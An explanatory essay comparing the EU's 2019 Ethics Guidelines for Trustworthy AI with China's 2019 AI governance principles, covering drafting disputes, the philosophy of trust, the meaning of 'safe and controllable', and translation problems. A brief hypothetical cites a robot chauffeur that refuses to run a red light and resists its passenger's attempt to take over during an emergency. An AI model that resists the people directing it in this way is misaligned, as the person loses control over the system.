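# AI principles in Europe and China: what "trustworthy" and "safe and controllable" require, and whether such guidelines change practice

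## What AI principles are and how the two documents were written

A set of AI principles is a published but not legally binding list of aims that AI systems or their makers should meet. The aims are usually broad, such as treating people fairly, protecting their privacy, working reliably and remaining under human control. Governments, companies, professional bodies and campaign groups issued many such lists between 2016 and 2019. On 8 April 2019 the European Commission published the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (the EU guidelines), which its High-Level Expert Group on AI (the expert group) had written. On 17 June 2019 a Chinese government committee published eight *Governance Principles for a New Generation of AI* (the Chinese principles).

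### Principles, standards and laws

Principles, technical standards and laws can all cover the same matter. Suppose a bank uses AI to sort loan applications. Under a principle such as "AI systems should be transparent", the bank decides what to disclose and to whom. A technical standard, written by a body such as the International Organization for Standardization, specifies details that a tester can check, such as which events the system logs, in what format, and how long the bank keeps the logs. Following a standard, like following a principle, is usually voluntary, unless a contract or a statute makes it compulsory. A law comes from a legislature, or from a regulator acting on a legislature's authority, and a bank that breaks it risks a fine or a lawsuit.

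The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) state that they are neither an official Commission document nor legally binding, and that they should not replace or discourage legislation.

The rush of principles had several causes. Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, begins with the spread of the technology. Research advances, cheaper computing power and plentiful data had brought AI into spam filters, navigation and news feeds, and reports of biased decisions and intrusive surveillance came with it. Governments were also drafting national AI strategies, and Singapore, Japan, Canada and Dubai made ethical principles an important part of theirs. Prestige was another motive. Smuha, a lawyer who coordinated the expert group at the Commission, writes of "a race for ethical leadership". The European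 experts also made a commercial case in their draft, arguing that people would take up AI only if they trusted it and that ethics could help Europe develop a distinctive brand.

A less flattering explanation is that principles are easy to adopt and can delay more burdensome requirements. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2019), a member of the expert group, used the term "ethics washing" in slides from March 2019 to describe cultivating ethical debate in order to delay, avoid or replace regulation. Both explanations can be true, since a company can worry about biased systems and also prefer voluntary principles to a law.

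By 2018 there were so many lists of AI principles that a firm selling across the EU could not tell which to follow. Smuha gives this confusion as one reason the Commission wanted a single European text that would go beyond abstract principles to practical steps.

### Some technical terms

The experts defined AI broadly, as human-designed systems that take in data about their surroundings, interpret it and choose actions towards a goal. Most such systems now contain a trained model, which is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A large model has many billions of them. During training, a program repeatedly runs the model on examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and changes the parameters slightly to reduce the error. No person writes the resulting rule, so even a model's developers often cannot explain a particular output. They test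 how well the model works on examples that they kept out of the training data. The European draft warns that if pictures of the same person end up in both the training set and the test set, the test is worthless.

Language models, which chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on, are trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. An agent is a system in which a model chooses a series of actions, such as searching the web, running code or sending messages, to pursue a goal that a person has set. The 2019 texts were written before language models and agents came into mass use, and mostly with other products in mind, such as systems that score applicants, recognise faces or recommend videos.

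### How the expert group worked

In April 2018 the Commission announced an AI strategy that aimed to increase investment, prepare for social and economic change, and establish a suitable ethical and legal framework. Two months later it set up the expert group to write ethics guidelines for people who build, deploy or use AI in their work. It also asked the group for policy and investment recommendations, which could include advice on new laws, for the EU institutions and member states.

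The group had 52 members from 28 countries, and 44% of the members were women by Smuha's count. According to Metzinger's slides, 23 came from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society, and only four of the 52 were philosophers. Google, IBM, Airbus and Zalando had representatives in the group. The chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, was a former Nokia executive who sat on the supervisory board of the software company SAP.

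Under its rules of procedure, the group adopted documents by consensus and voted only if consensus failed. Any member could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion. The group first met on 28 June 2018 and had to produce a draft by the end of that year and a final version three months later. This short schedule drew heavy criticism, some of it from the group's own members.

The draft came out on 18 December 2018. More than 500 people and organisations commented over the next six weeks, and the experts met representatives of the member states on 22 January 2019. Some commenters found the tone too pessimistic and others too optimistic. Many complained that the draft confused ethics with law, and some suspected ethics washing. The group submitted a revised text in March, and the Commission formally backed its requirements on the day the text was published in April.

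The final text runs from the abstract to the practical. Trustworthy AI has three components: it is lawful, ethical and robust. Four ethical principles come next, namely respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, a word that covers both openness about a system and the ability to explain its decisions. From these the group derived seven requirements:

1. **Human agency and oversight.** People can make informed decisions about a system and can supervise it.
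2. **Technical robustness and safety.** The system resists attack, has a fallback plan, and gives accurate, reliable and reproducible results.
3. **Privacy and data governance.** Personal data stays protected, the data is of good quality, and only people with a legitimate reason have access to it.
4. **Transparency.** Records allow others to trace how the system reached its output, someone can explain its decisions, and users know that they are dealing with a machine and what its limits are.
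5. **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness.** Developers avoid unfair bias, make the system accessible to people with disabilities, and involve those whom it affects.
6. **Societal and environmental well-being.** The system is sustainable, and its makers consider its effects on society and democracy.
7. **Accountability.** Outsiders can audit the system, its makers report harm and document their trade-offs, and people who suffer harm can obtain redress.

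The last layer is an assessment list, which turns each requirement into questions for a developer to answer. The experts had planned to test the list on real cases before publishing it, but ran out of time. They persuaded the Commission to run a pilot instead, from 26 June to 1 December 2019, with a survey, interviews and an online forum. The final version, ALTAI, followed in July 2020, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019).

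### What changed between the draft and the final text

Much of the revision was reorganisation. The draft had two components, "ethical purpose" and technical robustness, and included legal compliance in the first. After the complaints about mixing ethics with law, a small legal task force reviewed the text, and "lawful" became a separate component. The revision also merged eight of the draft's ten requirements into four (robustness with safety, privacy with data governance, human oversight with autonomy, and design for all with non-discrimination), left transparency and accountability as they were, and added societal and environmental well-being.

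The group also made deeper changes to the draft. It dropped one of the five ethical principles, beneficence, the duty to do good, after one of its most contested discussions. It had taken the five from AI4People, a project whose published framework had as its first author the philosopher Luciano Floridi, a member of the group. The group also added a section on trade-offs after commenters asked what to do when two principles conflict. That section contains the document's closest thing to a prohibition, which is that work on a system "should not proceed in that form" where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. The group left developers to judge when that was the case.

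The draft's first chapter also had a section on "critical concerns", covering identification of people without their consent, AI that passes itself off as human, mass scoring of citizens by public authorities, lethal autonomous weapons, and long-term risks. At the start of the section, the members admitted that they had not agreed on how far these areas raised concerns. The final version presents the critical concerns as examples in a closing section, next to a list of AI's opportunities. The draft's paragraph on citizens' rights had also included a flat ban, "Citizens should never be subject to systematic scoring by government", which is missing from the matching paragraph of the final text.

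### The dispute over red lines

The guidelines were well received overall. CSER, a Cambridge research centre whose co-founder Jaan Tallinn was a member of the group, reported that the *Financial Times* and many people in AI ethics had welcomed them. Metzinger's op-ed for the Berlin newspaper *Tagesspiegel*, *Ethics washing made in Europe*, called the result a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best text on the subject in the world. In the longer extracts that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre published as *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he described the guidelines as "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague".

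Metzinger's main grievance concerned red lines, meaning uses of AI that Europe should rule out. *No red lines*, by Klöver and Fanta, reports from interviews with members that Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the fashion retailer Zalando, had the task of defining these uses. After several workshops, they produced a list that included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automated identification by face recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise. Industry representatives then pressed to remove the term "red lines", and neither it nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final document. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) adds that Ala-Pietilä told Metzinger to remove every reference to "non-negotiable" uses. According to Metzinger, the industry members had said, "this word will not be in the document, or we are leaving".

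The published drafts can confirm only part of this. The proposed red lines had already become "critical concerns" by December 2018, so the decisive change happened before there was any public text to compare. The evidence for that change is testimony, and not only from Metzinger. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, also a member of the group, told Klöver and Fanta that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the trade association DigitalEurope, had made sure that the term "red lines" was removed. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who had worked with Metzinger on passages that the group did not use, shared his disappointment in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019). In a public comment on the draft, a director at Microsoft, which DigitalEurope represented in the group, said that the experts had "taken the right approach" in writing of concerns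 and not of red lines. The comment appears in a WIRED article of May 2019, reprinted on a blog as *The Rules Governing AI Are Being Shaped by Tech Firms* (2021).

Bonefeld-Dahl would not comment to Klöver and Fanta, but in the WIRED article she called the group's work balanced and denied that it had favoured industry. A Commission spokesperson told EUobserver that the members came from many disciplines and held diverse views, and that there were few ethicists because the group's work "didn't only focus on ethics". Smuha, who helped to run the process, gives the fullest defence. She points out that the consensus rule prevented any faction from imposing its text on the rest, that every member signed, and that nobody used the right to dissent. She answers the complaint that the guidelines have no legal force by saying that the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines and that expert groups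 cannot make law.

Smuha also writes that on the most controversial points the members often did not divide along the lines of industry, academia and civil society. Her examples are beneficence and artificial general intelligence (AI that could learn any intellectual task a human can). Other accounts support her on the second. Metzinger wanted a warning about very advanced or conscious AI, and Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, Floridi and the ethicist Virginia Dignum, threatened to resign over it. The examples that Metzinger cared about ended up in a footnote. But Smuha's examples do not include red lines, and none of the replies addresses the ultimatum.

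The consensus rule may explain more than either side acknowledges. It stopped any one faction from dictating the text, but it also let any faction willing to walk out block wording it opposed, so industry's willingness to leave mattered more than its numbers. Members from industry apparently threatened to walk out over red lines, and members from academia over long-term risks.

The loss of the red lines favoured industry, but in their policy recommendations of June 2019 the same 52 experts called on the Commission to explore binding rules for the critical concerns and to consider mandatory traceability and auditability for systems with a significant impact on people's lives.

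### The Chinese principles

Metzinger had written in April that the United States and China had nothing comparable to the EU guidelines. The Chinese text of 17 June is a different kind of document, with a preamble and eight short paragraphs that fill about a page. The National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee, a body under the Ministry of Science and Technology, wrote it. The Chinese government had used the phrase "new generation" in its 2017 national AI development plan.

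The committee published the principles over its collective name, with no list of members and no account of its discussions, so there is nothing to set beside the European record of drafts, comments and quarrels. Its purpose is clearer. In the preamble it gives the aims of promoting the "healthy development" of AI, balancing development against governance, and keeping AI safe, reliable and controllable. The eight principles, in the translation that accompanies DigiChina's *Chinese Expert Group Offers 'Governance Principles' for 'Responsible AI'* (2019), are these:

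1. **Harmony and friendliness.** AI should serve the common well-being of humanity, conform to human values, and respect human rights and the security of society.
2. **Fairness and justice.** Developers should protect the interests of everyone affected and remove bias from data, algorithms and products.
3. **Inclusivity and sharing.** AI should be environmentally friendly, help to upgrade every industry, narrow the gaps between regions and between social groups, and not lead to monopolies over data or platforms.
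4. **Respect for privacy.** Individuals have a right to know and to choose, and can withdraw consent to the use of their data.
5. **Safe and controllable.** Systems should become steadily more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, and by degrees auditable and traceable.
6. **Shared responsibility.** Developers, users and beneficiaries each carry defined responsibilities, people receive notice of risks, and nobody uses AI for illegal ends.
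7. **Open collaboration.** Disciplines, organisations and countries should work together towards a broad international consensus, with respect for each country's own approach.
8. **Agile governance.** Regulators should respect the way AI naturally develops, deal with risks as they emerge, and study the future risks of more advanced AI.

Both documents include privacy, fairness, transparency and accountability. The Chinese document says more about economic policy, including regional gaps and industrial upgrading, and has no assessment list. Its eighth principle covers the future risks of advanced AI, a subject the European experts argued over until the last hour of their last meeting. Neither document bans a specific use of AI. The Chinese document calls for a ban on "abuse and malicious application" without saying which applications it means, while the European document mentions weapons and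 citizen scoring but does not ban them.

The wording differs between English translations. In DigiChina's version of the second principle, developers are to eliminate bias and discrimination. In *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the version published by the state-run newspaper China Daily, they should do so "as much as possible". DigiChina titles the fifth principle "Secure/safe and controllable", while China Daily uses "Safety and Controllability".

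## What "trustworthy" and "safe and controllable" mean

The EU guidelines and the Chinese principles require many of the same technical properties. The European experts grouped them under "trustworthy", while the Chinese committee put most of them under "safe and controllable" (*anquan kekong*). Both terms are hard to define, because philosophers disagree about whether anyone can trust a machine, and a "controllable" system could be one that its owner, its users or its government can control.

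### The European definition

Under the EU guidelines, trustworthy AI must be lawful, ethical and robust throughout a system's life cycle. The European Commission uses "robust" to mean sound both technically and in its social environment. The experts considered each component necessary but not sufficient on its own.

Obeying the law is not enough, in their view, because laws can lag behind technology, depart from ethical norms or suit a problem badly. In 2019, for example, no EU law dealt specifically with companies selling software that supposedly read job applicants' emotions from their faces. Good intentions are not enough either, because a well-meant system can do harm by accident. A hospital might adopt a tool to find its sickest patients sooner, then discover that it fails on people unlike those in its training data. Robustness is also not enough, because a system can perform a bad task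 flawlessly, such as picking out peaceful protesters in a crowd. A medical research tool could be accurate and serve a good cause even though its makers used patient records they had no right to hold.

The experts assumed that developers already complied with the law, and offered guidance only on ethics and robustness. A company that followed all the guidelines would therefore still have to establish separately that its system was lawful. The experts did not rank these components. They wrote that where two of them conflict, society should try to bring them into line.

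A system can meet the definition even if nobody trusts it, and people can trust a system that falls far short of it. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, therefore separate the normative question of whether a system deserves trust from the empirical question of whether people trust it. The answers can differ, for example when a group with a long experience of discrimination sensibly distrusts credentials that satisfy everyone else.

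### Whether anyone can trust a machine

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier argued that trusting people, unlike merely relying on them, means relying on their goodwill. After someone has poisoned food in a shop, customers may stop trusting their fellow shoppers but still rely on them to behave, because they expect the shoppers to fear the new security guards. Immanuel Kant's neighbours are said to have set their clocks by his routine. If he had slept in one day, Baier wrote, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down or betrayed them. She defined trust, as a first approximation, as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will".

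Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, used this distinction against the EU guidelines. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A thing can be trustworthy only if it is the kind of thing that people can trust.
2. Trust is more than a confident prediction. A person who trusts someone expects them to act out of goodwill or out of a commitment, and may feel betrayed if they do not. A person who only relies on something can be disappointed by it, but not betrayed.
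3. Goodwill requires the capacity to care. An AI system feels nothing, so it cannot be moved by the fact that someone is counting on it.
4. Keeping a commitment, in the relevant sense, requires moral responsibility. An AI system is not a proper object of blame, whereas its developers and users are.
5. People can therefore rely on AI systems but cannot trust them, and it is a mistake to call the systems trustworthy.

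Ryan accepts that AI can meet several other usual conditions for trust. People can have confidence in a self-driving car, believe it competent, and make themselves vulnerable to it by getting in. That would be enough on the rational account, which treats trust as a calculated prediction about what someone will do. Ryan's second premise is meant to rule out this account, and Ryan defends it with an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter. A sexist employer treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal penalties. They can predict his behaviour and rely on it, but it would be odd to say that they trust him. Similarly, a lift that breaks down or a dog that tears up the sofa disappoints its owner but doesn't betray them.

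Herman Tavani imagines a harder case, in which his wife needs to get to hospital but a robot chauffeur will not drive through a red light and resists when he tries to take over the car. Tavani says he would feel let down, but that it would be unfair to speak of betrayal because the robot's software left it no alternative. Ryan concludes that the passenger's trust was misplaced from the start.

Most of the replies reject the second premise. *Trustworthy AI*, a response to commentators in this debate, appeals to ordinary speech. People say they trust their own well-maintained car and distrust a neighbour's old car that has not passed a safety test in years. If trust requires the possibility of betrayal, and cars cannot betray anyone, these people are wrong about their own attitudes, and anyone who defends that view of trust has to explain why the error is so common. This is a fair demand, but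 the explanation may not be difficult. People also say they trust a rope or a ladder, and "trust" in such sentences may just be a warmer word for "rely on".

The philosophers Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp give a more developed reply. As *Beyond the algorithm* describes their account, to be trustworthy is to be disposed to meet one's obligations. Goodwill can strengthen trustworthiness but is not essential to it. An artefact gets its obligations from its functions, which come partly from what its designer intended and partly from what it has done successfully in the past. A system strongly disposed to fulfil both kinds of function is as trustworthy as it can be. The account distinguishes trustworthiness from mere reliability, since a thing can reliably do something it has no obligation to do. Its weakness, at least in this short form, is that designers can have bad intentions. A tool built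 to reject as many benefit claims as possible would fulfil its function by rejecting valid ones.

The EU guidelines avoid that result by adding law and ethics to robustness. Giacomo Zanotti and colleagues, in *Keep Trusting*, defend a similar approach. They see no reason to define trustworthiness the same way for machines as for people. A definition for machines can combine reliability with features that reflect human values, such as fairness, transparency and respect for autonomy. On this view, "trustworthy AI" is a technical term, so the objection from goodwill does not apply to it.

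When an ordinary word becomes a technical term, readers still bring its ordinary meaning to it, which is Ryan's practical worry about "trustworthy". A customer who hears that a system is trustworthy may think it cares about customers, and a manufacturer may find it convenient to blame the machine when something goes wrong. Ryan is surely right that a carmaker cannot escape responsibility for a crash by pointing out that the car made its own decision. But this does not show that the word "trustworthy" makes the excuse any easier, and the article contains no evidence that it does. The same EU guidelines also require accountability from the people behind a system.

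Part of the support for the third premise is out of date. Ryan limited the argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, and described emotional responses in machines as programmed in advance. A single language model can now handle many kinds of task, and it learns such responses from text. These changes don't show that anything matters to the model, but the premise now depends on a claim about whether such systems feel anything.

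### Trust in makers and institutions

Someone who accepts the whole objection can still speak of "trustworthy AI" if they mean that people trust the humans and organisations behind a system. Ryan expressly allows this. A buyer on eBay relies on the website's software to process a payment, but trusts the company to deal with fraud. If the software harms the buyer, the company or its staff have broken that trust by failing to take proper precautions.

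The EU guidelines give this reading considerable support. The experts compared AI with aviation, nuclear power and food safety, where public confidence depends on firms, inspectors and rules as well as on the equipment. In their glossary they conceded that trust is not usually a property of machines, and asked that people be able to trust everyone involved in a system's life cycle. But they also listed the technology itself among the things that should deserve trust, and Ryan attacks this inclusion. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) likewise finds that the guidelines assume AI systems themselves can be objects of trust, and calls the assumption "non-trivial". The experts seem to have wanted both the technology and the people involved with it to deserve trust, and their readers disagree as a result.

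People need different evidence to trust an institution that uses AI than to trust the AI system itself. In the earlier example of a bank that uses AI to sort loan applications, an applicant who has to trust the bank would want to know how accurate the system is, but also whether the bank tests it, admits mistakes and corrects them, and whether anyone outside the bank can check. The guidelines put accuracy under technical robustness and these other matters mostly under accountability.

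Certification can connect the two. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* interprets the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, as an attempt to do this. High-risk systems carry the CE marking, which also appears on toys and electrical goods, to show that they conform to the law. A user has some grounds for relying on a marked system, because the provider has vouched for it and regulators oversee the process.

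This solution works only as well as the institutions do, and it is harder to apply when several organisations share the work. One company may train a language model, another adapt it for banks, and a third use it to assess customers, who have probably never heard of the first two. Philosophers also disagree about what trusting an organisation involves. Some think an organisation can itself have commitments to people, while others hold that anyone who trusts a company is really trusting the individuals in it, which for the loan applicant would mean trusting a large number of strangers.

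### Trustworthiness and acceptable risk

Like its experts, the Commission had a commercial reason to care about trust. Its 2020 white paper called lack of trust "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI". The AI Act also aims to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence", according to Article 1 as quoted in *Beyond Trustworthy AI*. Baier would have asked whether more trust is always good, since exploitation and conspiracy also thrive on it.

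Laux and colleagues argue that the Commission confused trustworthiness with acceptable risk in its 2021 proposal for the AI Act. The proposal banned practices whose risks the Commission considered unacceptable. It allowed high-risk systems onto the market if the risks that remained after precautions were acceptable, and it required an assessment before sale to ensure "a high level of trustworthiness". In many cases the developer could carry out this assessment without an outside auditor, so a system legally counted as trustworthy when its own developer judged its risks acceptable.

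What counts as acceptable depends on who is judging. If a welfare office's program wrongly accuses one claimant in fifty of fraud, engineers can measure that error rate, but their training does not tell them whether it is tolerable, and the claimants may well disagree with the office. Laux and colleagues call the approach paternalistic because it leaves such judgements to technical experts. The proposal defined roles for providers, users, distributors and public authorities, but none for the people a system makes decisions about.

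Their other main complaint is that an assessment before sale simply passes or fails a system, whereas they think trustworthiness has to be maintained through repeated checks, communication and accountability for as long as an institution uses the system. More openness does not always produce trust. When Britain required annual reports to Parliament on animal experiments, public mistrust of scientists and drug companies seems to have grown.

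Laux and colleagues trace the confusion to the EU guidelines, which, unlike the white paper, used the idea of acceptable risk. The experts asked developers to prevent "unacceptable harm", to stop work where no ethically acceptable trade-off existed, and to consider whether a system made an "unacceptable amount of inaccurate predictions". These quotations are genuine, but they prove less about the guidelines than about the 2021 proposal, since almost any document on safety will call some harms unacceptable. The guidelines also require explanation, redress and the involvement of affected people, which are procedures that no risk threshold can replace. Laux and colleagues acknowledge this, and see a tension between those requirements and the Commission's approach. The guidelines seem to have contained a broad idea of trustworthiness, from which the proposal took the part that was easiest to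 turn into a test.

*Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) suggests that a threshold of acceptable risk could still support trust, but only if the people who set it have legitimacy. It compares the Commission's proposal, under which developers had to reduce risks as far as possible, with the European Parliament's version, which openly weighed costs against benefits. Someone has to decide when risks can't be reduced further even under the Commission's rule, which looks stricter and seems to avoid political judgements. The Parliament's version was more explicit about who was qualified to make that decision.

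### Eight properties in one sentence

The Chinese principles do not define trustworthy AI. In DigiChina's translation, the idea appears once, in the first sentence of the fifth principle. According to that sentence, AI systems should "continuously improve" their transparency, explainability, reliability and controllability, and "gradually achieve" auditability, supervisability, traceability and trustworthiness.

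The two verbs describe different kinds of goal. A system can always become more transparent or reliable, so continuous improvement has no end. To "achieve" auditability, a system has to reach the point where an outsider can examine it. The committee set no deadline for this and no test of whether a system has succeeded, and it defined none of the eight terms.

The sorting makes rough sense. People outside a system do the auditing, supervising, tracing and trusting, and some of these are easier if the system is already transparent and explainable. But controllability depends just as much on what outsiders can do, and the committee placed it among the properties to improve. Traceability is also possible before explainability improves, because a company can keep full records of its data and design decisions today, even if nobody can explain why its model gives a particular answer.

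Under the rest of the principle, people should pay close attention to the safety or security of AI systems, make them more robust and resistant to tampering, and develop the ability to assess and manage the systems' safety. One short paragraph covers topics that the European experts divided among at least four requirements: human oversight, technical robustness, transparency and accountability.

It also reverses the European order. In the EU guidelines, trustworthiness is the general aim, and robustness and human oversight are parts of it. In the fifth Chinese principle, being safe and controllable is the general aim, and trustworthiness is one of the eight properties that serve it. The Chinese word for "trustworthy", *ke xinlai*, is also narrower. In it, *xin* means to trust and *lai* means to rely or depend. Because the word combines trust and reliance, which Baier distinguishes, the objection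 that people can only rely on machines would have little force against the Chinese text.

This reversal is only weak evidence that Europe and China have different priorities, with Europe seeking public acceptance and China seeking control, because it rests on a heading in a one-page document. Later Chinese documents do not follow the same order. *Explainable AI* (Long, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists several of them. An industry self-regulation convention of August 2019 puts "safe and controllable" first among five principles, beside transparency, privacy, clear responsibility and inclusiveness. A white paper on trusted AI of July 2021 has almost the same five items, but it follows the European arrangement by presenting them as elements of trustworthiness, with "reliability and control" first.

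### Where the phrase comes from

Chinese officials used the term *anquan kekong* for computers well before they used it for AI. English translators usually render this earlier use as "secure and controllable". Officials worried more about foreign suppliers spying through the computers, sabotaging them or cutting off support than about the computers acting on their own. This concern grew after 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed the extent of American surveillance.

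In an early test of the idea, China's banking regulator and other government bodies called on banks in September 2014 to adopt secure and controllable technology, with a target of at least 75% of their information technology by 2019. Detailed rules followed in December, including demands concerning suppliers' source code. Foreign technology companies and governments saw the rules as a way to push foreign products out of the market, and the regulator suspended them in April 2015. The phrase appeared again in the National Security Law of July 2015, which made it a national aim that core network technology, critical infrastructure, and the information systems and data of important sectors be secure and controllable.

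A closely related phrase, *zizhu kekong*, explicitly includes independence. *Zizhu* means autonomous or self-directed, and in technology policy it usually refers to technology that China develops or owns itself. Foreign companies suspected that *anquan kekong* was a more diplomatic way to say the same thing. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, gave them some grounds for the suspicion in 2017, when it explained the new Cybersecurity Law and treated the law's phrase "secure and trustworthy" as equivalent to both *zizhu kekong* and *anquan kekong*. But it also said that the requirement applied equally to Chinese and foreign products, and described it in terms of the customer's rights. A supplier should not use its product to take customers' data, secretly control their devices, or exploit their dependence on the product to limit their choices.

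In September 2018 the phrase "safe and controllable" entered a series of national standards for evaluating information technology products, including processors, operating systems and office software. Similar language was already in use in AI policy. The national AI plan of July 2017 called for the "safe, reliable and controllable" development of AI, and President Xi Jinping repeated the three adjectives to the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, in October 2018. In May 2018 Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, called "safe and controllable" the highest principle of AI. Officials and executives therefore already knew the phrase when the expert committee used it as a heading in June 2019.

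In this context, however, "safe and controllable" had a different meaning. The fifth principle does not mention foreign suppliers or domestic ownership. Its eight properties apply to AI systems from any country, and the seventh principle calls for international cooperation. Independence from foreign technology remained a goal of Chinese policy, but officials increasingly used a separate phrase for it. At a Politburo session on AI in April 2025, Xi used *zizhu kekong* for the chips and basic software that China wanted to build, and "safe, reliable and controllable" for managing the risks of AI.

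The properties in the fifth principle have lasted too. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic proposal of October 2023, calls for AI technology that people can audit, supervise, trace and trust. These are the four properties that systems were supposed to achieve gradually under that principle, but the Initiative omits the word "gradually".

### Safety, security and translation

The Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security". In English, safety usually concerns accidents and security concerns attacks. A self-driving car that fails to detect a cyclist is unsafe, while one that a hacker can steer remotely is insecure. The German word *Sicherheit* also covers both meanings. The European experts likewise dealt with both under one requirement, technical robustness and safety.

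The more important difference is that *anquan* in China extends from the cybersecurity of AI models to "content security for sensitive political topics" (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*). A chatbot that discusses a forbidden subject may therefore present an *anquan* problem, even if it is accurate and no one has tampered with it. International discussions of AI safety tend to concern extreme risks, such as losing control of a very capable system. When a Chinese document lists *anquan* risks, an English reader cannot tell from the word alone whether it means extreme risks, ordinary hacking or political speech.

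The two English versions of the principles deal differently with *anquan* and with several other expressions:

| Chinese expression | DigiChina | China Daily |
|---|---|---|
| *anquan kekong* (安全可控), the title | Secure/safe and controllable | Safety and Controllability |
| *zhubu shixian* (逐步实现) | gradually achieve | no equivalent |
| *kang ganrao xing* (抗干扰性) | tamper-resistance | anti-interference performance |
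| *pinggu he guankong nengli* (评估和管控能力) | assessment and management capabilities | assessment and control capacities |
| *shehui anquan* (社会安全), in the first principle | societal security | social security |

The translation "social security" is misleading, since most English readers will think of pensions and benefits. "Tamper-resistance" suggests a deliberate attacker, but interference can also come from a dirty camera lens or a noisy signal, so the China Daily version is clumsier but closer to the original. *Guankong* combines the words for managing and controlling, but someone who read only the DigiChina translation would not see that the idea of control returns at the end of the principle.

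Omitting "gradually" changes the structure of the sentence. In the China Daily version, people should continuously improve the first four properties "to make the systems more traceable, trustworthy, and easier to audit and monitor". This wording turns the four goals into effects of the improvements, and into matters of degree. The Chinese sentence has no words for "to make" and puts one list after the other. DigiChina's version is more accurate here, so it is a better starting point for arguing about how demanding the principle is.

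Translation mistakes can also make Chinese documents look stranger than they are. In the list by Long and colleagues, the second principle of the 2019 industry convention is "Transparent and Releasable". The Chinese words for "explain" and "release" share the character *shi*, and the phrase almost certainly means "transparent and explainable".

### Who is meant to hold control

*Kekong* means "can be controlled", but the Chinese phrase does not specify by whom. The fifth principle calls for "assessment and management capabilities" but does not specify whether companies, regulators or both should have them. A robot taxi, for example, might have a stop button for the passenger, a remote control room at the operating company, and a link that lets the city halt every taxi at once. Any one of these would make the taxi controllable, but the choice would affect what the passenger, the company and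 the city could each do.

The history of the phrase suggests one answer. When the Cyberspace Administration explained it in 2017, it gave control to the customer and treated the supplier as the threat. For AI, that would mean a hospital should be able to run, inspect and switch off a diagnostic system without depending on the goodwill of the company that sold it. The sixth principle partly fits this reading, since it gives people a right to know about risks and assigns responsibilities to developers and users, but it does not give users any power to intervene.

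Another answer is that control belongs to humans in general, as opposed to machines. The first principle mentions the well-being of humanity, and the eighth includes research into the risks of more advanced AI. Later Chinese texts are more explicit, and the committee's code of ethics of September 2021 requires that AI always remain under human control.

Sheehan and Singer also see a political meaning in control. They say that the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which China's cybersecurity standards committee TC260 helped to publish in 2025, reflects a fear that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". They make the remark only in passing, but their account of Chinese regulation supports it, because they identify control over politically sensitive content as the main force behind the country's binding AI rules so far. A government whose AI rules began with limits on what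 AI systems may output is unlikely to see control as a matter only for a system's operator.

One system can satisfy all of these readings, up to a point. A state that wants to be able to stop a dangerous AI system will also want its operators to be able to stop it. Interests conflict when a user wants a system to do something the authorities forbid, or when the authorities want access to a system its owner would prefer to keep closed. The fifth principle does not indicate whose wishes should prevail. The European text is more specific because it calls the requirement "human agency and oversight" and connects it with people's ability to make informed decisions. But "human" is also ambiguous, since it could mean the customer, the employee operating the system or the government inspector.

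## How far the major sets of principles agree

China has endorsed two international sets of AI principles that European governments also support, and researchers who count the topics in such documents report wide agreement. Some scholars think the documents agree on little more than vocabulary. Governments with very different aims can sign the same text if its terms are as open to interpretation as "human" and "controllable".

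### Who issued each set, and who endorsed it

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI principles on 22 May 2019. All 36 member countries at the time signed up, as did six others. Five principles concern AI itself: inclusive growth and well-being, human-centred values and fairness, transparency and explainability, robustness and safety, and accountability. Five recommendations on government policy follow. The OECD revised the text in May 2024, after chatbots and image generators had come into wide use, and added wording on misinformation and other subjects.

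China belongs to the G20 but not to the OECD. On 9 June 2019, G20 ministers meeting in Japan endorsed principles taken almost word for word from the OECD's. The Chinese government had therefore accepted an international text on transparent, robust and accountable AI eight days before the Chinese expert committee published its own eight principles, so some overlap between the Chinese and European principles is likely.

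The Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence from UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, is the most widely endorsed text. All 193 UNESCO member states adopted it in November 2021, though the United States was not a member then. It is much longer than the OECD principles and has chapters on policy areas such as education, gender and the environment. It also says that governments and others should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, a provision similar to the sentence on citizen scoring that the European experts dropped from their draft.

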